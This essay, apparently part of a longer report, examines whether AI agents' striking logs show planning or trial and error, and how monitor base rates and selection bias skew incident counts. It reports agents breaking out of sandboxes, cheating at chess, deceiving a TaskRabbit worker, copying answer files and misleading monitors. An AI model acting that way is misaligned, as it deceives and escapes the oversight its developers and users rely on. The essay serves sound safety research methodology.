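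Tracing the winning program back through its ancestors reveals a series of improvements, each building on the last. A series of improvements would appear even if the loop learned nothing. If every candidate's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the i-th candidate would be the best so far with probability 1/i, so 1,000 candidates would set an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5 records. A chart of the best score would typically rise more than half a dozen times. A rising chart therefore doesn't prove that a loop builds on earlier candidates, although real loops do, and so advance further.

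The ancestry can include what looks like a deliberate sacrifice. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a loop in which a coding agent rewrites its own software. It raised its score on a programming benchmark from 20 to 50 percent. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents. The loop kept many branches open, including weaker versions as well as the leaders, and one branch that passed through weaker versions happened to produce the best agent. A person reading only that line of descent might mistakenly conclude that the agent had accepted a temporary loss for a later gain.

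### Passing a find from one run to the next

Agents in the same experiment can accumulate progress without such a program if they share a place to store files or messages. If 100 agents each attempt the first step of the six-step route once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent. If that agent records how it succeeded, all 100 can start from the second step in the next round. The chance of completing the route in six rounds is 96 percent, although no agent makes more than six attempts.

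The last agent's log would be especially misleading because it would show the agent carrying out five steps without a mistake and then getting the sixth right on the first attempt. Only the shared notes, and the logs of the agents that wrote them, would show where the route came from. OpenAI's agents could take this kind of shortcut by using the message board they set up in July 2026.

Anthropic tested what agents gain from sharing findings as they search for security bugs in 15 open-source projects. It started 45 agents with the same prompt, gave each its own virtual machine and let them talk on a common forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported bug was real and new. In the comparison group, each agent worked alone on an assigned part of the code.

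Using Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 bugs with 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But roughly half of the swarm's bugs were outside the core folders, and Anthropic had confined the independent agents to those folders. Anthropic considers the yields within the core code comparable. Counting only half of the swarm's bugs lowers its rate to about 5 per million tokens, and because the independent agents found only 21 bugs, chance could account for much of the remaining gap.

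Only 12 bugs appeared in both sets, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. That describes the swarm's contribution better than the independent agents', because the swarm found more than half of the bugs they found, while they found under 5 percent of the swarm's. If the code contained many bugs and each group found a sample of them, the overlap would also be small. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. For the core code, where the swarm found about 133 bugs, the same method gives 133 × 21/12, or about 230 bugs that these agents could find. The real number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy bugs.

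The comparison does not isolate how much sharing contributed to the swarm's success, because the two groups also differed in where they could look and how long they ran. Anthropic observed a division of labour. The agents built their own tools, specialized in particular types of bug and kept finding new bugs at a roughly constant rate. Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform uncoordinated search in future.

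### Reinforcement learning as an earlier search

In all these cases, the failed attempts are somewhere in the experiment's records. But when a model repeats a habit it has already learned, the failed attempts happened during training, before the experiment began. Reinforcement learning is itself a search by trial and error, which strengthens behavior that earned a reward.

Suppose a model uses some trick in 1 of 1,000 attempts at a training task, and each reward for it raises the odds of using it again by half. (Real updates vary in size, and unrewarded attempts also change the odds.) The model will need about 1,000 attempts to hit on the trick and about 3,000 to reach an even chance of using it. About 14 more attempts will then take it to 99 percent. A developer who checks the model early in training will rarely see the trick, but a little later the model will use it right away, without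 appearing to search for it.

Training can shorten a whole sequence in the same way. At first, an agent may take many wrong turns while completing six steps, and only a few runs finish in time. Runs with fewer wrong turns are more likely to finish and earn the reward, so training gradually removes the wrong turns until the agent takes the six correct steps in a row.

Trial and error can look much like foresight, even in agents that don't use a language model. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek over hundreds of millions of rounds. The seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps. The hiders then learned to move the ramps out of reach and lock them in place before the seekers could move. In a single round, it looks as if the hiders anticipated what the seekers would do and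 removed the tool they would need. Across the whole of training, one can see that the hiders lost many rounds before they learned to do this.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills and how much it makes them more reliable at what they can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to find, on the first attempt, solutions they could already find within a few hundred. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, reports that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions to problems that the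 original model failed to solve no matter how many times it tried.

Training can also produce the ability to plan. If tasks vary so much that no fixed sequence works twice, models that work out a route for each one will score higher. Evidence that training rewarded a certain kind of success therefore does not by itself show whether the model learned a routine or learned to plan.

### A disputed discovery

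It is also hard to divide credit between search and insight when the result is welcome. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The new system includes a long run of repeated DNA, as does CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

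*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that Anthropic's team set up with a single brief. Agents were to look through a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. The celebrated find came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it had noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting this, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar.

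Anthropic's researchers see this as the kind of noticing that usually takes an expert. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that ordinary software sorts sequences by features somebody chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of anomalies. They also traced the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which is good evidence that the agent recognized the pattern rather than making a lucky remark. The search still matters, because the agent could only notice what the campaign put in front of it, and the 949 sessions and 19 reports gave it many chances to come across something odd. Rerunning the same session many times would show how often the model spots these repeats.

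Researchers also chose the family of enzymes and the database before the search, and the people who read the 19 reports afterwards decided which to pursue. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the technical report describes the search as running "without human intervention", but says the researchers directed the later analysis, with Claude writing and running the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

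Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the find was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing and had discussed the work with Claude. Mestre raised the possibility that Claude had been trained on those conversations, which would make its apparent insight closer to recall. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Hunt's *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (2026) reports that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

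Other biologists object to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post arguing that spotting a strange cluster of genes is often easy compared with the real work of finding out what it does. Anthropic does not yet know what the system does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR who read the preprint, still called the find "genuinely intriguing".

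The objection about novelty concerns who was first, but an agent can notice something for itself that others already know. The published record supports an account in which people chose the area to search, a mass search covered it, and one agent recognized something that nobody had told it to look for. None of these steps required a plan to find that particular system.

### Whether searching excludes planning

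Some critics conclude from mechanisms like these that agents are searching, not thinking. Salvaggio and Dooms come close to this view when they describe the July attack as "pathfinding" and "trial and error", respectively. The view is attractive because it explains a lot with few assumptions. Retries, a scorer and a place to keep results can produce long, effective and surprising sequences, so there is no need to assume that any agent foresaw the outcome at the start.

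The usual reply is that a search is only as good as the options it tries. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued in their 1975 Turing Award lecture that intelligent problem-solving consists of search, and that the intelligence lies in avoiding most of it. The six-step calculation assumed that the agent picks a working action 5 percent of the time. Suppose instead that it chose blindly among 1,000 actions at each step, only one of which works. Fifty attempts would then get it past a step only about 5 percent of the time, and the expected number of complete successes among 30,000 runs would be about 0.0004. So 50 blind attempts at each step do no better than one attempt by the original agent. Most of the achievement lies in the model's ability to pick a working action 5 percent of the time.

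The program-search loops support this reply. AlphaEvolve needed about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch, and it performed better with stronger models. In Anthropic's bug search, a swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266 bugs and a swarm of weaker Opus 4.8 agents found 41, although the two swarms may not have used the same number of tokens.

But an agent can make good guesses without planning. It may try the right file early because its training data included thousands of descriptions of similar systems, or because training rewarded it for opening such files. Even when it reasons explicitly, it may consider only one step at a time. After an error message, it may infer that it lacks permission to read a folder and look for an account that has it, without any idea of what it will do once inside. Six such sound inferences produce an orderly route that the agent never represented as a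 whole. By the definition used here, this is still trial and error, though an intelligent form of it.

Planning differs from trial and error in where the search takes place. A chess player who considers six moves and rejects five before touching a piece is planning in the ordinary sense. An agent can do the same in its chain of thought by listing several routes, following each to its likely end and choosing one. An agent that runs six commands to see which works is instead searching by acting in its environment. Most long runs contain both kinds of search.

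An agent may have had a plan even if its log is full of failures. Someone trying to get through six locked doors with a large bunch of keys may try 20 keys in each. The failed attempts show that this person didn't know which key fitted, but he or she may have had a complete plan for reaching the last room before trying the first key.

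## How the choice of which logs to read misleads

Reading 30,000 logs at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Developers instead find logs to read by searching for keywords, using a classifier (a program that sorts logs into suspicious and ordinary), or hearing about a strange run from a colleague. These methods all favour logs that look striking, so the logs people read are not a fair sample.

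Suppose a developer searches the logs for the phrase "without anyone noticing". The results will include agents that wrote this about their own actions, but also agents repairing a program that should update itself without anyone noticing. The search will miss an agent that hid something and wrote nothing about it.

After Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests, it searched about 481 million logs. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 logs had found only three because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling logs for METR.

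The wider search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. A scan for internet access also provides little evidence about agents that misled their users inside a sealed sandbox.

An OpenAI monitor scanned tens of millions of the company's internal coding runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, but these were probably easy to catch, since employees tend to notice the most conspicuous cases.

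Some monitors check only a sample of activity. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes one that checks 25 percent of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If the sampling is random, each alarm represents about four such events among the coding agents' actions and about 500 in the other traffic.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

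Suppose 3 of 30,000 runs contain a real plan to cheat. A classifier catches 90 percent of such plans and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other runs. On average, it will flag 2.7 runs with a real plan and 300 without one, so about 1 in 112 flagged logs will contain a plan.

In general, let b be the base rate, s the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f the share of innocent runs that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged logs that are real is then sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). When b is much smaller than f, as it is here, most flagged logs are false alarms no matter how many real cases the classifier catches. Even catching all three plans would raise the share of flagged logs that are real to only 1 percent.

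The developer can run a second check on the flagged logs. Suppose this check also catches 90 percent of plans but wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent runs. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, it will remove nearly all the false alarms, and about 89 percent of the remaining logs will contain a plan.

| Logs | With a plan | Without a plan | Share with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
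| All runs | 3 | 29,997 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 2.7 | 300 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both, with independent errors | 2.4 | 0.3 | 89% |
| Flagged by both, with shared errors | 2.4 | 30 | 7.5% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on whether the two checks make independent errors. If the second check examined all 30,000 runs, it would wrongly flag about 30. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, almost none of those 30 are among the 300 that the classifier wrongly flagged. But both may wrongly flag the same kinds of log. For example, an agent writing test cases for a fraud detector may produce a lot of text about hiding payments. If all 30 of the second check's errors are among the classifier's 300, only 7.5 percent of the logs that pass both will contain a plan.

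Two checks that read the same chain of thought are especially likely to make the same mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the most serious of the company's four incidents because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the break-in as part of a simulation. Another monitor reading the same text might well have made the same error. A check that looks only at which files and servers the agent touched is closer to independent.

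Requiring two alarms also misses more real plans. If each check independently catches 90 percent of real plans, both will flag a given plan 81 percent of the time. With three real plans, the developer's short list will be mostly correct, but there is a 47 percent chance that it omits at least one of them.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged logs only loosely limits how many plans they could contain. If a developer reads 300 of them and finds no plans, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the share that contain one, so up to about 300 of the nearly 30,000 unflagged logs could still contain a plan. To rule out more than a few, the developer would have to read most of the logs.

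Whether most alarms are false depends on the base rate, which may be unknown, so dismissing every flagged log as a false alarm would also be a mistake. If 300 of the 30,000 runs contained a plan instead of 3, the same classifier would flag 270 runs with a plan and 297 without one, and nearly half its alarms would be correct.

### Looking for many things at once

Developers usually look for many kinds of strange behaviour, such as lying, hiding files or seeking extra permissions. Suppose they run 20 searches, each of which wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent runs, and the errors are independent. An innocent run then has an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of being flagged by at least one search, so about 5,500 of the 30,000 runs will be wrongly flagged. To keep the total near 1 percent, each search could flag no more than about 0.05 percent of innocent runs.

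Comparisons between models need a similar correction when they cover many kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer gives an old and a new model 10,000 runs each and counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model conceals a failed test nine times and the old model once. If both models were equally prone to this, the chance that the new model would account for at least nine of the ten cases would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent. But with 20 kinds counted, there is a greater chance that at least one would show such an uneven split, so the result is weaker evidence that the new model is worse than it would be if the developer had counted only concealed test failures.

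But the developer made 20 comparisons and would have reported whichever looked worst. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the probability by the number of comparisons. This gives 220 in 1,024, or 21 percent, so a result like this could easily be chance. If all ten cases had come from the new model, the corrected probability would be 20 in 1,024, or 2 percent, and the difference would be much harder to dismiss as chance.

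The correction reduces false alarms but also hides some real differences. The sensible response to a nine-to-one split is to run both models again and count only concealed test failures. Because the developer chose this single comparison before the new runs, it needs no correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons is impossible when someone decides what counts as strange after reading the logs. Suppose someone browsing logs finds it strange that an agent renamed its notes so that the scorer would skip them. Many other actions might have seemed just as strange to the same person, so nobody knows how many comparisons to correct for.

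Researchers can correct for this by writing down a definition of the action and looking for it in runs they didn't use to choose it. If the renamed notes were a one-in-a-million accident, 30,000 new runs have a 3 percent chance of containing another case. If the model does this once in 10,000 runs, the chance is 95 percent. A second case would be strong evidence that the model has a lasting tendency to do it, whether through habit, planning or something else.

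If new runs cost too much, the developer can randomly split the existing logs in half before anyone reads them, look for oddities in one half, and count how often they occur in the other. With 15,000 runs in each half, the chance of finding another case in the second half is 1.5 percent for the accident and 78 percent for the tendency.

### What 698 incidents can show

These problems are harder to correct when the logs come from the public, because nobody knows how many runs there were. *Scheming in the wild*, by researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It counted 698 separate "scheming-related" incidents. The term covers scheming proper, in which an action is both against the user's wishes and concealed, but also actions that meet only one of those conditions.

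The search returned 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and used a word that suggested either scheming or a reaction such as shock, surprise or fear. It therefore favoured incidents that had alarmed somebody. A cheap language model, told to include borderline cases, kept 183,420 of the posts.

Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence, such as a screenshot, of behaviour for which a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than an ordinary one. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

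The classifier calculation applies here too. The 895 posts are about 0.5 percent of those Claude scored. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one innocent post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, and Claude agreed with the two human reviewers' joint scores slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. Claude's error rate may be much lower than one in 400, but 52 posts are far too few to tell. Even with no false alarms in the test, the upper bound on that rate would be about 6 percent.

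The most widely repeated result is that the researchers found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month (319) as in the first (65). Statistical tests show that day-to-day variation is very unlikely to explain a rise this large, but they don't show what caused it.

The number of incidents in such a collection is roughly the product of four things: how many runs took place, how often agents misbehaved per run, how often users noticed and posted good evidence, and how often the search and scoring picked up the posts. If agent use grew 2.5-fold in those months and users became twice as likely to post a clear screenshot, the count would rise fivefold even if agents misbehaved no more often per run. If use had instead grown tenfold and only the agents' behaviour had also changed, a 4.9-fold rise would mean that misbehaviour per run had fallen by about half.

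The study makes two comparisons to account for public attention. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so people complaining more in general cannot explain the whole increase. But neither comparison measures how many people had started to give agents access to their files, email and servers, and an agent that can delete files can upset its user in more ways than a chatbot can. Several new coding models and OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, came out during those months.

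The researchers acknowledge most of this. They list more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in propensity as possible causes, and say their method cannot reliably track propensity over time. To estimate propensity, they would need to know how many interactions gave a model the opportunity to scheme, including those where it didn't. They also say that many users never report what they see, and conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. Unreported incidents make the true number higher than the reported count, but false alarms make it lower, and the study measures neither.

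A better comparison would use posts about ordinary agent failures, such as screenshots of coding agents breaking a program by mistake. If those also rose about fivefold, wider use and more posting would explain most of the increase. If they only doubled, it would be more likely that the agents had changed.

The count has moved up and down since then. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report about the same think tank's Loss of Control Observatory, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. July's count was nearly double June's, but its daily average of about 9.9 was slightly below March's peak of 10.5. In the 30 days to August 7, the average reached 11.3, about 7 percent above that peak. A headline about July could therefore report either a near-doubling or a return to about the level of March. These changes could reflect new models behaving differently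 or a shift in public interest, since both can happen within a few months.

*Scheming in the wild* drew only on posts from X, whose users are disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and warns that this may over-represent coding agents. One company's model may appear most often in the sample only because developers on X use it most.

News-based collections have a similar problem because they depend on what journalists choose to cover. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor based on news articles. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Entries in the monitor also vary in how many incidents they cover. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry that covers more than 300 incidents from the observatory.

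AI companies' internal counts of incidents are hard to interpret without the number of runs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. If there were 30,000 incidents in 481 million runs, the rate would be about one in 16,000, which would suggest a rare failure. If there were only a million runs, the rate would be 3 percent, which would suggest that something was badly wrong with the models or the tests.

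A count without a denominator is still useful. If enough of the incidents are genuine, it gives a minimum for how many happened. It can also show which kinds of misbehaviour occur outside laboratories, and a sudden jump is a good reason to investigate. *Scheming in the wild* compares this kind of evidence to the British scheme that lets patients report side effects of medicines. Those reports can alert a regulator to a problem, but measuring how often a medicine causes it takes a different kind of study.

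### The lesson from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which also funded the observatory's prototype, argue that research on scheming has repeated the mistakes of research on ape language. In a famous case, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". Admirers thought she had invented a new expression, but she might have been making one sign for the water and another for the bird. Nobody could tell from the anecdote, because the researchers noted the most impressive combinations without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

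The psychologist Herb Terrace, who later doubted that the apes were forming sentences, recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Similarly, at the start of the twentieth century, the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unconscious cues from its trainer. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

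Summerfield and colleagues first criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. Without the full record, it's hard to know how much of the scheme came from the model.

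Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. Some studies in effect compare a model with perfect behaviour, so even random errors would make it fall short. One experiment on cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might simply have been bad moves. But OpenAI's o3 also tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim of cheating.

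Summerfield and colleagues' third complaint is that the theory is weak. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals, one of them sinister, such as avoiding shutdown, and report that it sometimes follows the sinister one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with harmless goals. If a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better, it may waver, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Without a theory of how scheming differs from following confusing instructions, researchers cannot use the experiment to tell them apart.

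Finally, they think researchers too readily use words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and intentions. They recommend that anyone reporting an anecdote also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. They also recommend that researchers add control conditions, define the theory they are testing, and avoid mental language that the evidence doesn't support. Researchers should also pre-register their studies, they argue, committing to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data so that they can't choose a hypothesis after seeing the results.

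### When one log is enough

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on several of the criticised papers, welcomed the criticism and agreed with much of it, but he argued in his reply that how much evidence a study needs depends on its purpose. A study of how likely a model is to misbehave needs good control conditions. A study of what a model is capable of may need only one demonstration, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to have happened by chance. And one violation is enough to show that a model doesn't always follow its developer's rules.

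Hubinger's last point is right. If a developer claims that its agents never leave the sandbox, one authentic log of an agent leaving the sandbox refutes the claim, however the reader found the log. A single case can also justify action when the harm is severe. A company that finds one agent deleting a customer's database should restrict its agents' permissions before it works out how often this happens.

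Hubinger's point about capability is harder to apply to agents that run in large numbers. He also warns that it is easy to overestimate how sophisticated a behaviour is. Retries, shared notes or selection of the best run can produce six well-chosen steps that may seem too sophisticated to be luck, even if no one planned the whole sequence. A single demonstration is much more convincing when the complete record rules out these explanations.

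Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the argument about single cases and answered it with an example from tennis. A player who calls an opponent's good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and one call doesn't show which. The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Hubinger argues that a behavior can occur, while the tennis example is about why it occurred and whether it will happen again.

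Hubinger disagrees with Summerfield and colleagues about using mental language for AI models. Hubinger considers it the most accurate way to describe the character that a model plays, since the character can have goals even if the underlying model doesn't. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor whose villainous role doesn't reveal how the actor will behave offstage. In practice, a developer needs to know whether the same character appears across many tasks, and checking that requires more than one log.

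The example of the unlocked answer file involves three separate claims: that an agent can open the file and copy from it, that this happens in one run in 10,000, and that the agent does it because it planned to cheat. One authentic log is enough to show that it can happen. Establishing the rate requires a count of runs, including those in which it didn't happen. Establishing the reason requires evidence about how the agent chose the action, usually from experiments that change the agent's circumstances and compare the results.

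Whether agents can behave a certain way, how often they do, and why they do are separate questions. An accurate rate doesn't show whether an agent acted from a plan or a habit, and one well-documented plan doesn't show how common such plans are. Readers can easily confuse the three questions in reports of the 698 incidents. If even one incident is genuine, agents can behave this way outside a laboratory. Readers may then also take the fivefold rise as a change in the rate and the word "scheming" as an explanation.

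### What a report of a striking log should state

A good report gives readers enough information to judge which of these claims it supports. Suppose a developer runs an agent on repair tasks 30,000 times and finds three runs in which it copied from the answer file. The report should include the number of runs and how the developer found the three logs. Perhaps a search for commands that read files outside the project folder flagged 240 logs, and two people read all of them, along with 300 unflagged logs chosen at random. If the developer noticed the first case while browsing, they should disclose that and estimate the rate from new runs.

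Three cases in 30,000 runs are a rate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400 if the runs are independent. The interval accounts for random variation but not for cases the search missed. The search probably missed few, because opening a file normally leaves a command in the log. A search for lies would miss many more, so its report should include a test of how many known lies it finds.

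The report should also describe comparable logs in which the agent didn't copy the answers. If the answer file was within the agent's reach in only 1,200 of the 30,000 runs, the agent copied from it in one of every 400 runs where it could. The other 1,197 logs are worth reading too. If in most of them the agent listed the folder, saw the file and went back to the repair, the three cases look like rare departures from its usual behaviour. If it never came across the file in those runs, it copied the answers every time it found them.

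## What a plan is and what counts as evidence of one

Even a complete log from an experiment with a known number of runs may not show whether the agent had a plan. Here, an agent has a plan if it represents a goal and at least some intermediate steps before it acts, and these then govern its later choices. An agent that writes only "I want to pass these tests" has a goal but no steps, so it does not have a plan. Neither does an agent that lists four steps and then does something unrelated, because the steps did not govern its choices.

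A goal governs an agent's choices if a different goal would have led to different choices. If a developer could replace the goal of copying the answers with the goal of repairing the program, an agent with a plan would stop heading for the answer file. An agent that still opened the file would be acting out of habit. The agent may represent its plan in its chain of thought, in a file of notes, or only in the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes between reading text and writing it.

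### Bratman and Dennett on intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), treats an intention as a commitment that shapes later reasoning. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he also plans to meet a friend then. When it is time to leave, the intention normally controls what he does, and he doesn't reopen the question unless something relevant changes. People start with partial plans and fill them in as they go, because deliberating takes time and "we are not frictionless deliberators". By this account, an agent committed to copying the answers would look for a way to get them into its program, reject options that conflict with its other plans, and not reconsider copying at every step.

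Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from prediction instead. An observer who takes what he calls the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't qualify, he argues, even though one could credit it with a desire to stay where it is. The strategy adds no predictive power there, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. Similarly, a reader of a finished log who knows that the agent ended up with the answers can always invent a goal that leads to them. The explanation is worth more if it predicts something the reader didn't know, such as what the agent does when somebody moves the file.

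Dennett's test is looser than the definition used here. He applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat, and it would also work for an agent with a reliable habit, at least in familiar surroundings. But he argues that the more varied the situations in which a system behaves sensibly, the more its success limits how it could work inside.

Neither account requires consciousness. Bratman describes intentions by their role in reasoning and action, and he discusses which version of his theory would suit an artificial planner with limited resources. Dennett's later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), covers any system that the strategy predicts, "whatever its innards". A developer can therefore investigate whether an agent planned to cheat without first deciding whether it experiences anything.

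### Plans inside the model

The most direct evidence of planning comes from altering a model's activations and observing what changes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model must already have selected "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen call this planning only if a representation of the later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made the models write "an" less reliably, and amplifying those features where a model had failed made it write "an" more often.

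Finding information about a future word inside a model isn't enough to show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Researchers could predict its later numbers from its activations, but it needs no plan to write them. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that such information may also be there because it helps the model produce the current word.

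In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this difference with rhyming couplets. In all three model families, they could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used that information when writing the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026), which uses other measures, reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, so researchers still disagree about how common planning is. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

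These experiments concern a few words, while an agent's run can last for hours. They still refute the argument that a model cannot plan because it writes one token at a time.

### Marks of planning in a log

Developers can seldom run such experiments on a long log, so they look for signs of planning in what the agent did. One sign is early effort that helps the agent only later. Suppose an agent may take 200 actions and spends the first 60 building a tool that reads the scorer's files, without touching the faulty program. It may have planned to use the tool, or training may have given it a habit of building tools first. Among thousands of agents, a few will also spend 60 actions away from the task by chance and then find a use for the result. An experiment loop can also look planned when it keeps a weak version that later leads to a strong one, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Early effort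 is better evidence of a plan if the agent had seen an easier option and chosen not to take it.

Another sign of a plan is that an agent finds a new route to the same goal after being blocked. Dennett describes a woman who learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. An onlooker can predict that a car will arrive with a bottle in it, whichever route it takes. An agent that keeps trying to get the answers by different means behaves similarly, but trial and error can produce the same pattern. Suppose that after each block, two of the ten things the agent might try next lead towards the answers. An agent choosing at random would pick one of those two after three blocks in a row with probability 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent. If 30,000 runs each contain three blocks, about 240 will show this pattern by chance. Training also rewards persistence, so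 an agent may try every way it knows to open a locked folder even if it has no use for the contents. Habit is a less likely explanation when the routes have nothing in common except where they lead.

An agent may also look for information and say how it will use it. For example, it may write that it needs to know when the scorer starts so that it can have a file ready by then. This is good evidence of a plan if the agent writes it before searching, looks up little else, and then uses the information as stated. An agent that habitually reads every file at the start of a run will come across the same fact even if it has no plan. So will an agent that opens 80 files after its repair fails, and if it explains afterwards why it opened the useful file, a lucky find will look like a targeted search.

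Trial and error has difficulty producing steps that are useful only together, because the agent gets no feedback that would lead it to keep the early ones. Suppose an agent creates an account on one machine, schedules a task on another and changes a folder's permissions on a third, with no visible effect until the task runs at midnight. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of occurring in a run, all three will occur together about once in a million runs, and the chance of seeing this at least once in 30,000 runs is about 3 percent. If only two steps were needed, about three of those 30,000 runs would contain both. Habit is a more serious alternative to planning than chance is. System administrators often take such steps together and manuals list them in order, so an agent may reproduce the whole set as a learned routine.

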